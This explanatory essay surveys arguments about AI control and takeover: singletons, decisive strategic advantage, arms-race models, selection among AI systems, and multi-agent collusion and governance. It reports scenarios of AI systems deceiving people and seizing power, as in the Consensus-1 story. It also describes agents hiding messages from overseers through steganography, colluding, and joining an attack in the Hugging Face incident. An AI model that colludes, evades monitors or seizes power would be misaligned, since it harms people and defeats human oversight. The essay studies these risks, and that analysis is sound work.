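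The reader pointed out that the argument has to allow for a system that starts out aligned, because it claims that alignment isn't enough. That seems right, and Petillo confirmed that he had assumed alignment at the start, because an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone even without selection.

Petillo replied that a system still confined to a laboratory could probably persuade its developers to stop. If it had already spread around the world, shutting down could make things worse, because the parts that were hardest to switch off would survive and multiply. Ellen added that selection might change the system's goals before it discovered the danger. Early shutdown therefore remains an option, but only if the system understands the problem before it becomes hard to stop.

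### Whether anyone has published a proof

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof of substrate-needs convergence that other researchers can check. Some supporters of the idea have called it provably true. But *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for volunteers to work on the problem with Ellen, said that no theorem in mathematical notation yet showed that AGI can't be controlled well enough. It said Landry had formalised his reasoning with computer programs and his own analytical language, which other researchers couldn't readily follow.

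Landry and Sandberg arrived at a simpler model over five conversations. It uses functions that turn strings of ones and zeros into an output, and "hashiness" measures how thoroughly a function mixes its input. For example, a world might be described by 100 random bits. If the world is safe whenever the first bit is 0, a controller has to watch only that bit. If it is safe whenever the number of ones is even, a controller that sees 99 of the bits can only guess whether the world is safe.

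The model could show precisely when control becomes impossible, but its relevance depends on how closely the real world resembles the second case. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking the air molecules, because only their average matters. The volunteers hoped to draft at least one paper by the following April, but no finished version seems to have appeared. Even a successful proof would have covered only the first half of the argument. The call postponed the second half, which was to show that uncontrolled effects converge on conditions that kill people.

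Horizon Omega invited Sandberg, Landry and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to its *Limits to Control Workshop* in Louisville in June 2025 to help make the field more formal. That month, Yao (2025) claimed in *The Alignment Trap* to have five independent proofs that alignment is impossible. One is meant to show that safe policies have measure zero, which roughly means that a policy picked at random has no chance of being safe. But developers don't pick policies at random, and a set with measure zero can still contain options they could choose deliberately. For example, a bakery can order a whole number of sacks of flour, although whole numbers have measure zero among the real numbers.

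Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control, defined as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. By that standard, people don't completely control aircraft or power stations either. The strong reading of Landry's claim requires a proof that even sufficient control, meaning control good enough to keep people alive, is impossible.

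Some of this research looks for limits that don't require an AI system to understand its own effects. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any definition of harm must be incomplete and that even simplified forms of self-checking are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Young proposes safety limits that hardware enforces regardless of what the software does, just as a fuse cuts the current at a fixed level. Such limits could protect people from many systems now in use, but they might not hold in machinery that maintained itself, because it would also replace its own fuses.

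## A single dominant system and how it could arise

Ellen expects AI to escape control whether one system dominates or several coexist. To test that claim, we need to know what one dominant system would look like. Such a system is called a singleton, though the term covers more than single machines. In Bostrom's definition, a singleton has a single agency at the top that can both prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land.

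### What counts as a singleton

A world government, whether democratic or dictatorial, would usually qualify as a single dominant system. The United Nations doesn't, because it can't tax people or stop a powerful member from ignoring it. Even a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies in space were close enough to challenge it.

A treaty can be a singleton if it enforces itself and covers enough. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Suppose following the code costs a country $10 billion a year, and the better treatment is worth $50 billion a year if all other countries follow it and proportionally less if fewer do. A country then gains by joining once more than a fifth of the others have joined, and each new member increases that gain, until every country joins. The code also has to be detailed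 enough that the world acts as if it had common goals. A treaty that only banned one weapon wouldn't be a singleton, since its members would still pursue their own goals on everything else.

An AI system is dominant if no person, state or other AI system could threaten it or block its plans. Being the most capable system in the world isn't enough, because people might still be able to switch it off. A dominant system doesn't have to run everything. Bostrom describes a machine that guarantees security and leaves the rest to people, who would hardly notice it.

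It is harder to say whether many copies of one AI count as a single agency. If every bakery runs its own copy of the same purchasing agent, the copies bid against each other for flour, so they aren't one agency. They might be if they all served the same goal. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as a single agent. The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt that identical software is enough to make agents act as one, since nearly all the agents involved ran on one model and some still refused to join the attack.

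The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, uses "AI singleton" more narrowly, to mean an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans. According to the book, a monopoly over AI development or a very rapid rise in AI ability would make a singleton more likely, while decentralised development would make it less likely.

None of this settles whether a singleton would be good for people. It could stop arms races, but if it turned out badly, no other state would be left to overtake it or take in refugees.

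Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the growth of human organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nation states and international bodies. He also expected better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, though cryptography might make some kinds harder. But such forecasts have failed before. A commenter in *Pause at least after unipolarity*, a LessWrong discussion, recalls Bertrand Russell's 1950 prediction of a global war, a world government or a collapse in population by 2000. The commenter also cites the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who suggests that a single power may seem the natural outcome only because centralised solutions are easier to imagine.

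### The ability to take over

A singleton could form peacefully, but much of the debate concerns an agency that could impose itself on everyone else. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this power a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of it as technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination".

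An agency can have such an advantage and not use it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) points out that a company with a well-behaved AI might decline to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

The usual historical example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's book, writes that human considerations kept the Americans from using their lead to form a singleton, and that a dominant AI might face few such barriers. The United States probably could not have conquered the world with the few bombs it had then, but the example is still a reason not to assume that a leader will always press its advantage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several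 groups could each hold a decisive advantage at different times without using it to secure their influence over the future. That may be right for an advantage large enough to remove all risk, but most real leads still leave some risk.

An agency could reach this position by outgrowing its rivals or by disabling them. Rivals could also form a singleton by merging.

### Outgrowing rivals

Suppose two companies' AI systems improve along the same path, but one company started earlier by a time *L*. If capability doubles every *T*, then at time *t* the leader has 2^(*t*/*T*) times the starting level and the follower has 2^((*t* − *L*)/*T*). The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of

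2^(*L*/*T*)

"Capability" here could mean the amount of useful research that a company's AI systems do in a day.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a one-month lead | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| Month | 2 times | 8 times |
| Week | about 20 times | about 8,000 times |

A three-month lead is small if AI capability doubles every year but enormous if it doubles every week. Weekly doubling would probably happen only if AI research began to accelerate itself. Even then, the lead would be that large only if the leader's advances didn't spread to its rivals.

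The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated that assumption in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that an AI system able to improve its own design could go from modest to overwhelming ability in one place, before the rest of the world caught up. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements by many firms, which would sell their improvements to one another and copy those of competitors. The whole economy would then speed up, and no single project would outgrow everyone else.

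Much of this dispute is about how much progress a company can keep to itself. Hoffman describes two cases. If companies earn most by selling or renting out their best AI, a rival with money can use it to build its own. If most improvements work only inside the project that made them, the leader could at some point stop selling and put all its AI to work on improving itself. It would lose revenue and need investors or a government to pay for its chips in the meantime.

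Kokotajlo accepted much of Hanson's picture. He assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, with progress spread across many projects, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. In his view, several countries in the past 300 years could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, steamships with iron hulls made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster. Technology projects often have leads of that size. The Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even though it had spies inside the American project.

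Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival learns ten new ideas a month, so the rival needs ten months to catch up. If shared research then makes everyone ten times faster, the rival learns 100 ideas a month and needs only one month. To stay ten months ahead, the leader would now need 1,000 secret ideas.

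He compares the two companies to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. The table above describes this situation. Shared research shortens the time gap between the companies, like a strong wind behind both cars.

The correction can remove all growth in the leader's advantage. If the lead *L* shrinks in the same proportion as the doubling time *T*, then *L*/*T* doesn't change. A three-month lead at yearly doubling becomes a lead of about a week at monthly doubling, and the leader is still only 1.2 times ahead. So the outcome depends more on whether progress speeds up through private or shared work than on how fast it gets.

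Kokotajlo stood by his conclusion that a gradual rise can produce a decisive advantage, though he admitted he was confused about how his corrected model fits with history. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that a company doing 30% of the important research would probably gain such an advantage. The company might not need to fight, because it could gain control of its government through lobbying. In the discussion under his review, he accepted that his original argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread.

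### Copying, theft and physical limits

A follower can also move faster than the leader did. Hoffman points out that catching up may take less research than exploring, because the follower already knows which approaches work. During the Industrial Revolution, England passed laws to keep its new machines from spreading abroad, but people smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to leak less than whole economies do, since fewer people know their secrets and rivals have less time to steal them.

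A trained model is a file, so a thief who copies its weights gets the finished product without repeating the research, though the thief still needs enough chips to run it. In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), China's leading company starts more than six months behind and closes the gap by stealing American models.

Physical limits could end a period of rapid doubling before the leader gets far ahead. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four colleagues, gives a worked example. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability has halved every year, and AI then makes this research 100 times faster. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the easy improvements ran out. Even ten halvings would make training only 1,024 times cheaper, so on this measure the leader would never get 8,000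 times ahead. The follower would reach the same limit three months later, erasing the leader's advantage unless the leader had used the time to gain something lasting, such as factories or control of a government.

### Disabling rivals

A company eight times ahead in research might still be unable to dominate anyone. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this question by comparing the time needed to attack with the time needed to defend. They assume that an AI system first goes through a period of development, which takes the same time *D* for everyone. The leader then needs a time *A* to prepare its attack. The rival starts later by a lag *L* and needs a time *F* to prepare its defence. The leader succeeds if

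*D* + *A* < *L* + *D* + *F*

*D* appears on both sides, so it cancels, and the condition becomes *A* < *L* + *F*. In this model, the systems' development time makes no difference.

In one example, *A* is 100, *F* is 50 and *L* is 51. If these are days, the leader's attack is ready on day 100 and the rival's defence on day 101, so the leader wins. If a shortage of resources makes both attack and defence take half as long again, the attack takes 150 days, while the defence is ready after 75 + 51 = 126. The rival then survives, even though the leader's head start is the same.

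In this simple version, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that there are only two systems, that they don't bargain, that the leader attacks once and as soon as it can, and that an attack always works against a rival that hasn't finished its defence. They show how someone who expects a lag of months and an attack within days could put the chance that one system wins at 92% or more. That number illustrates the method and isn't evidence about real AI systems.

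Attacking may well be quicker than defending, at least in cyberwarfare. If a system has 100 security flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding one that the defender hasn't fixed. The defender is safe only after finding nearly all of them, which may become possible if it can search very thoroughly.

Even a leader that could probably win might not attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, the threshold rises to 80%.

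Rivals might also act before the leader becomes dominant. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which saw a rival's AI project heading for dominance could sabotage it, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that knows its rivals would do this should not expect a race for dominance to succeed.

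This kind of deterrence depends on rivals knowing how advanced a project is and acting in time. If capability doubled every week, a government that took a month to decide would face a project about 20 times as capable as the one it had first discussed. Deterrence is therefore likely to work better against a slow rise than a fast one, and better against data centres that satellites can find than against hidden improvements in software.

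In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, which authoritarian states could use to conquer the world. He wants democracies to stay ahead, and adds that every month of lead also matters for safety because a tight race is the most dangerous situation. But a larger lead would also give rivals a stronger reason to attack before democracies gained the military advantage.

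In the AI Futures Project's scenario of such a standoff, Iran destroys part of an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, Russia and China hint at a nuclear response, and the United States agrees to negotiate. Kokotajlo found this a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the Americans might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have followed.

### Merging by agreement

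Rivals that expect a destructive fight have a reason to share control instead. Suppose two AI systems compete for resources worth 100. The weaker one would win a war 30% of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting would give the weaker system 24 on average and the stronger one 56. Any peaceful split that gives the weaker system between 24 and 44 is better for both than fighting.

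Human rulers can only promise to keep such a bargain, but Hoffman suggests that AI systems could keep it by changing their own goals. The stronger system would rewrite its goals to include spending an agreed share of the combined resources on the weaker system's goals.

Bostrom called one version of this route unification by treaty. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of one chapter of his book, he thought a world with several superintelligent systems might still become a singleton. An international agreement could bring this about and help avoid wars and arms races. It could also happen through a second transition, in which a later breakthrough gives one system a decisive advantage that none had before.

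The main difficulty is that each side may plan to break the treaty as soon as it is strong enough. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, the leading American and Chinese AI systems address this by jointly designing a successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Both sides then replace their old systems with it, step by step, while inspectors watch.

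Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power, and one side breaks the agreement when Consensus-1 runs on 30% of its machines. That side can use only its other 70 units, and it faces 130: the other side's 100 plus the 30 of its own that now follow the treaty. If it had broken the agreement at the start, it would have had 100 units against 100. Cheating therefore becomes riskier as the replacement goes on, but the first steps still require some trust or close inspection.

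In *AI 2027*, the agreement is a fraud against people. The two AI systems build Consensus-1 to serve their own goals. Consensus-1 has no rival, so it is a singleton, and it later kills almost everyone.

The AI Futures Project's scenario uses a similar device, called Consensus-1, with three AI systems, only one of which really serves people. They agree to give 50% of outer space to the Chinese system, 25% to a rogue American one, and 25% to the one that serves the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 has to run on new chips that can't run anything else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between many of the remaining chips. The three systems keep their separate goals, so the result is more like Bostrom's self-enforcing code than a single ruler.

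Both scenarios are fiction by professional AI forecasters. They explain how a merger could work, but their similar endings aren't independent evidence that it would happen, because the 2026 scenario borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. The 2026 scenario's writer wondered whether the similarity reflected something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the bargain implausible because one system is much more powerful than the other and negotiations tend to run into difficulties. The stronger system may prefer to wait until it no longer needs a deal. Gatlen also expects advanced AI systems to worry that their direct successors won't share their values, which would make them reluctant to hand over power. The AI Futures Project partly concedes this risk, since the AI systems in its scenario are never quite sure that they built the agreement into Consensus-1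 correctly.

### Whether a single ruler would hold together

An essay in the political magazine Palladium argues that no singleton is possible, because no mind or government can stay unified. It gives several reasons:

- A ruler's values depend on assumptions about the world, and its own success changes the world until those assumptions no longer fit. The essay's example is the American idea of liberty, which has become much less clear since the 18th century.
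- Any large system needs specialised parts, such as an army and a treasury. Even if the parts agree on final goals, they compete for resources.
- Groups stay united mainly against outside resistance. A singleton would have no outside enemy, so its parts would turn on each other.
- Results in logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, suggest that no reasoning system can fully predict its own behaviour. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, spent years looking for designs that would provably keep their goals, without success.

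The first three points describe real pressures against one agent enforcing a fixed set of values forever. But Bostrom's singleton doesn't have to be that unified. He compares it to a liberal democracy, which contains many groups with conflicting goals. Countries with rival ministries and regions have lasted for centuries, though unlike a singleton, they had neighbours to fear. A singleton could also limit itself to a few rules, such as a ban on private armies, and let its parts disagree about everything else.

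The results in logic prove less than the essay suggests. Like Rice's theorem, they limit what a general method can establish about every case. They don't show that two data centres running the same software will go to war. A research programme can also fail because its problem is hard, even if the problem is solvable.

At the other extreme, Hoffman assumes that a singleton would always be stable. Bostrom says only that one might be, if it had good enough surveillance and security. Whether a system's goals would drift is a separate question from how it gains power. But even if Palladium is right, a singleton that lasted only fifty years could still do permanent damage.

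### Gaps between developers today

No AI developer currently seems to have anything close to a decisive advantage. *AI 2027* put its fictional leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project saw several companies competing for the lead, and its new scenario put two American rivals only one month behind. These are forecasters' assumptions, but the change suggests that the leader's position had come to look less secure.

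Models whose weights anyone can download were also close behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, a three-month lead makes the leader's methods about 1.3 times as efficient as a rival's, and a one-month lead about 1.1 times. The rival could make up either difference by buying more chips.

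The same lead in months could matter much more later. If doubling times fell to a month and the leader kept its three-month lead, it would be eight times ahead. If shared research shortened the lead as progress sped up, the leader might never get much further ahead than it is now. We can't tell from today's gaps which will happen, because companies still publish or sell much of what they learn, or lose it to competitors.

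Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, using their best systems for their own research and telling outsiders less about them. Rivals would then have fewer products to study and copy, and the gap between released models could stay small while the gap between the companies' best systems grew.

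The number of rivals can also fall for reasons unrelated to research. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two trailing American companies merge after a scandal at the leading one. The president then forces the former leader to sell most of its computing power to the merged company, and within about a month three American competitors have become one.

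## Many advanced systems in competition and cooperation

Several powerful AI systems may coexist for a while and still give way to a singleton. In a multipolar outcome they continue to coexist, which means no system becomes able to defeat the others and they don't all merge.

A leader can be stronger than each of its rivals and still be unable to dominate them. Suppose the leading system has 40 units of resources and three rivals have 20 each. The leader could beat any one of them, but together they have 60. If its resources grow 10% a year faster than theirs, it takes a little over four years to match all three combined. Rivals that expect this can form an alliance and hold the leader back, as European states often did.

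Empires stopped growing partly because their generals and officials had ambitions of their own. An AI system that could send out loyal copies of itself might not have that problem, so a balance of power among AI systems could be less stable than one among states.

### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

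Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *μ* is large, teams differ greatly in skill, so cutting precautions rarely decides who wins.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, the best team leads the second by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety level below 0.3, so winning would be worth at most 0.3 to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to cut its precautions. At any higher safety level, the leader would lose the race. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the race is more dangerous when the lead is small.

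Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even that. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 6 | Five teams, *μ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
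| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

When *μ* is 1, five teams are more dangerous than two whatever the teams know. When *μ* is 6 and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams. If everyone's capability is public, adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two, so the leader takes more risk.

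Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. In this model, teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are never worse off than teams that know something. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can prevent the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. They recommend reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge.

The model assumes a single winner, so it describes a passing stage rather than a lasting multipolar world. In the model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they can't slow down after a near miss the way OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Still, today's developers are close in capability and their models' test results are published, which resembles the case in which everyone's capability is public. The danger in that case depends mostly on *μ*, which nobody has measured for AI.

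### Selection among AI systems

If several systems survive the race, competition can keep changing what kinds of AI exist. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will favour selfish ones. By "selfish" he means that an AI behaves in ways that spread its own designs or habits at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Natural selection needs three conditions:

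- Variation, meaning that AI systems differ, for example because firms give them different goals and limits.
- Retention, meaning that new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate them.
- Differential fitness, meaning that some kinds spread faster than others.

AI systems already meet all three conditions, but these don't determine which traits spread. Hendrycks argues that competition between firms does. If one firm tells its AI not to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other firms may copy it. Similarly, a firm can easily drop an AI that is simple to switch off, but may keep one that has become part of its daily operations.

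The obvious objection is that developers do the selecting. Farmers bred cattle to be docile, and AI companies can discard models that lie. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, has room for both views:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

*z* is 1 for an agent that cuts corners and 0 for a careful one, and *z̄* is the share of agents that cut corners. *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves, and *w̄* is the average. The first term is the effect of some agents spreading faster than others, and the second is the effect of changes between generations.

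Suppose half of all purchasing agents cut corners, and their number grows 15% a year while the number of careful agents grows 5%. After a year, this difference in growth raises the share of corner-cutters from 50% to about 52.3%. If developers then find and correct a tenth of the corner-cutters, the share falls to about 47%. Developers can therefore outweigh the market, but only for faults they can detect, as with checks on self-maintaining machinery.

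Hendrycks tells an anecdote about a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog kept rescuing children and receiving steaks until people realised that it was pushing them in. People chose which behaviour to reward, but they couldn't see everything the dog did. Similarly, a developer who rewards an AI for seeming useful may get one that only seems useful.

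Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where buyers can't judge quality and developers would fall behind their rivals by being stricter. It is weaker where customers notice bad behaviour and leave, or where a law binds every developer. He accepts that enough coordination could stop the process, and suggests better training incentives, built-in consciences and institutions that restrain cheats.

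### Harm without a culprit

Competition could also go wrong without any particular system being to blame. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described such a case, the "production web", in a 2021 essay called *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Researchers publish a new method, and software companies use it to build assistants for managers.
2. The assistants turn out to be able to do most of a manager's job. Companies that automate management outgrow those that don't, and eventually some automate even the chief executive.
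3. The automated companies do more and more of their business with each other, supplying materials, machines and services.
4. People still get plenty of goods from them, so it is hard to tell whether the companies serve human interests, and regulators struggle to keep up.
5. When people finally agree that the companies are harming them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.
6. The companies keep expanding production and use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

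In this story, changing one company wouldn't help much, because a competitor would take over its business. Critch concluded that safety research should study the process that connects the companies as well as the AI inside each one.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the discussion of the essay. He thought the disaster depended mainly on AI systems failing to do what their owners wanted. If a shareholder's AI worked in her interest, it could explain what the companies were doing and help her prevent the disaster. Greenblatt later made a similar reply to the argument about gradual disempowerment. Christiano also expected that those who spent money on people would fall behind their competitors only slowly, because keeping people safe and well would cost a small part of a very rich economy's output.

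The machine economy that grew 20% each period shows why the size of that cost matters. When its owners gave people a tenth of its output, it gradually became tiny compared with an economy that gave them nothing. If it instead starts with 100 units and gives people a fixed 1 unit each period, it has 5 + 95 × 1.2ⁿ units after *n* periods, while a rival that gives them nothing has 100 × 1.2ⁿ. It always stays above 95% of its rival's size, so giving this amount barely weakens its competitive position.

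This supports Christiano if people need a fixed amount of what machines produce. But if they need land that machines also want, the cost of meeting that need can rise as the economy grows. His first point, like Greenblatt's, offers less to people who own nothing.

### When cooperation lasts

Competitors can also gain by cooperating. Suppose the agents of two bakeries can save money by sharing lorries and telling each other honestly how much flour they need. If both are honest, each gains 3 a week. If only one lies, to get the lorry first, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If both lie, each gains 1. In a single week, each agent does better by lying, whatever the other does.

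Now suppose they meet every week, and each stays honest until the other lies, after which it always lies. Let *δ* be the weight an agent gives to next week compared with this week. It is lower if the agent is impatient, or if the two may never meet again. Staying honest is worth

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*)

Lying now gains 5 once and 1 in every later week, which is worth

5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

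Honesty is worth at least as much as lying if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which means that the weight *δ* is at least one half. Cooperation can then last, but it isn't guaranteed to start, because if both agents expect lies, both will go on lying.

The same calculation applies when two mills keep the price of flour high. With the profits from the earlier pricing example, $412 for undercutting, $337 for keeping the price high and $223 for competing, the condition is

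*δ* ≥ (412 − 337) / (412 − 223) ≈ 0.40

The mills' agents therefore need even less patience than the bakeries' agents. Long memories make both kinds of cooperation easier, and so would the ability to read each other's code. So better cooperation among AI systems isn't necessarily good for people, because it may come at their expense.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure among groups of AI systems. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two agents for one bakery each assume the other has ordered the flour. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when they could both gain. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

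A remedy for one problem can make another worse. Better communication would help the two agents that forgot the flour, but it could also help the mills fix prices. An overseer can't rely on reading what agents send, because they may hide messages in ordinary text, a practice called steganography.

Hammond and colleagues list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may have private information or be unable to make credible promises. Small changes in a network can spread, and systems that adapt to each other can form unstable feedback loops. Competition can select for bad traits, a group can develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, and attackers can exploit the connections between agents.

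Testing agents one at a time isn't enough, because errors can build up as agents pass results to each other. If each agent passes on a correct result 99% of the time and nobody checks, a chain of ten gets the right answer about 90% of the time, and a chain of 100 only about 37%. Aligning each agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict, because the owners may want different things. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents in groups and learning from fields such as financial regulation that already deal with many interacting parties.

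The report mainly describes possible problems. It doesn't estimate how often each would occur, and many of the remedies it lists are proposals for research.

### General intelligence from a network of lesser agents

A network of agents might also become much more capable than any of its members. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first arise this way, and they call the result patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent divides up the work of preparing a financial report, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs calculations on them. The first agent then writes the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

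The argument for a patchwork is mainly economic. Most tasks don't need the most expensive model, so firms will buy cheaper specialists and software to choose between them. Common formats such as MCP make the specialists easier to combine. A new program that divided up work better could suddenly make the whole network more capable, even though no individual agent had improved.

People could also be part of the network. The agents might set the goals and hire people for narrow or physical jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, but it wouldn't meet Ellen's definition of AGI because it would depend on people to maintain it.

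Tomašev and colleagues based their case partly on the limits of single models, noting that most had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. By May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Single systems can therefore do more than they could when the paper came out, although specialists may still be cheaper.

A patchwork might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve, and for stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information. They propose four layers of protection:

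- The market's rules would keep agents behind monitored gateways, link each agent to a legal owner and halt trading after a sudden surge.
- Each agent would have to pass safety tests before joining, and authorised people would have to be able to stop it.
- Human overseers and monitoring software would watch the whole network for dangerous clusters.
- Law and insurance would assign responsibility for harm, and limits on size would stop one group of agents from gaining too much power.

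One of the market rules would require agents to deposit a bond before risky work and forfeit it if they misbehaved. In the repeated game, this could deter collusion. Suppose colluding agents gain 3 a round, competing agents gain 1, and an overseer catches collusion 20% of the time. A bond of 10 then costs colluders an average of 2 a round, so they gain no more than if they competed. If the overseer catches only 5% of cases, the bond has to be 40.

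Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because overseers can observe and regulate transactions more directly than a system's thoughts. This works only if agents can't easily move their transactions elsewhere. The Hugging Face incident, in which agents set up their own message board, is a warning that they may be able to.

The proposal also has economic weaknesses. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but these work only if buyers trust them and will pay the higher price. The central bodies that run the market would also have great power, and a company, a government or the network itself might take control of them.

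*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) presents a design for an economy of agents, but much of the system doesn't exist yet. The paper concedes that its monitoring covers individual agents and pairs but can't detect a dangerous cluster of agents. It also doesn't model how the cost of safety could drive careful agents out of the market.

### The case for many systems

When there are many systems, some can also protect people from the failures of others. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that also promotes the Foresight Institute's grants for decentralised technology, argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of a single centre. One centre could impose its values permanently, and ruthless people would compete to control it. A flaw that its own testers missed could affect everyone. Rivals might also attack it before it became too strong to challenge.

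The essay also appeals to history, where concentrated power has often accompanied totalitarian rule and societies with several centres of power have been more resilient. That record is a good reason to distrust a human dictator with an AI system. It is weaker evidence about a balance of power among AI systems, because the powers in past balances all needed human workers and soldiers.

In Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, which both the essay and Tomašev and colleagues discuss, AI could be very capable without a single powerful agent. Each service would do a limited task, such as translating a contract or designing a part, and some would help develop new services. Together they could do nearly everything people can, though none would need a broad goal. Under the patchwork argument, much of this picture is right, but a network of limited services may still act like a general agent.

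Limiting each part's access would reduce that danger. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, a small operating-system core that lets a program use only the parts of a computer for which it has explicit permission. Its designers proved mathematically that it enforces these limits, and it withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The bakery's agent could likewise be allowed to order flour but not to change its own spending limit.

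Having many systems also gives people more chances to correct mistakes. If the first one goes badly, developers can learn from it before building the next, and people can use other systems to contain it. Suppose a single dominant system would have a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If there were instead ten independent systems, each with that same chance, the chance that more than half are flawed would be only about 0.015%, but the chance that at least one is flawed would be about 65%.

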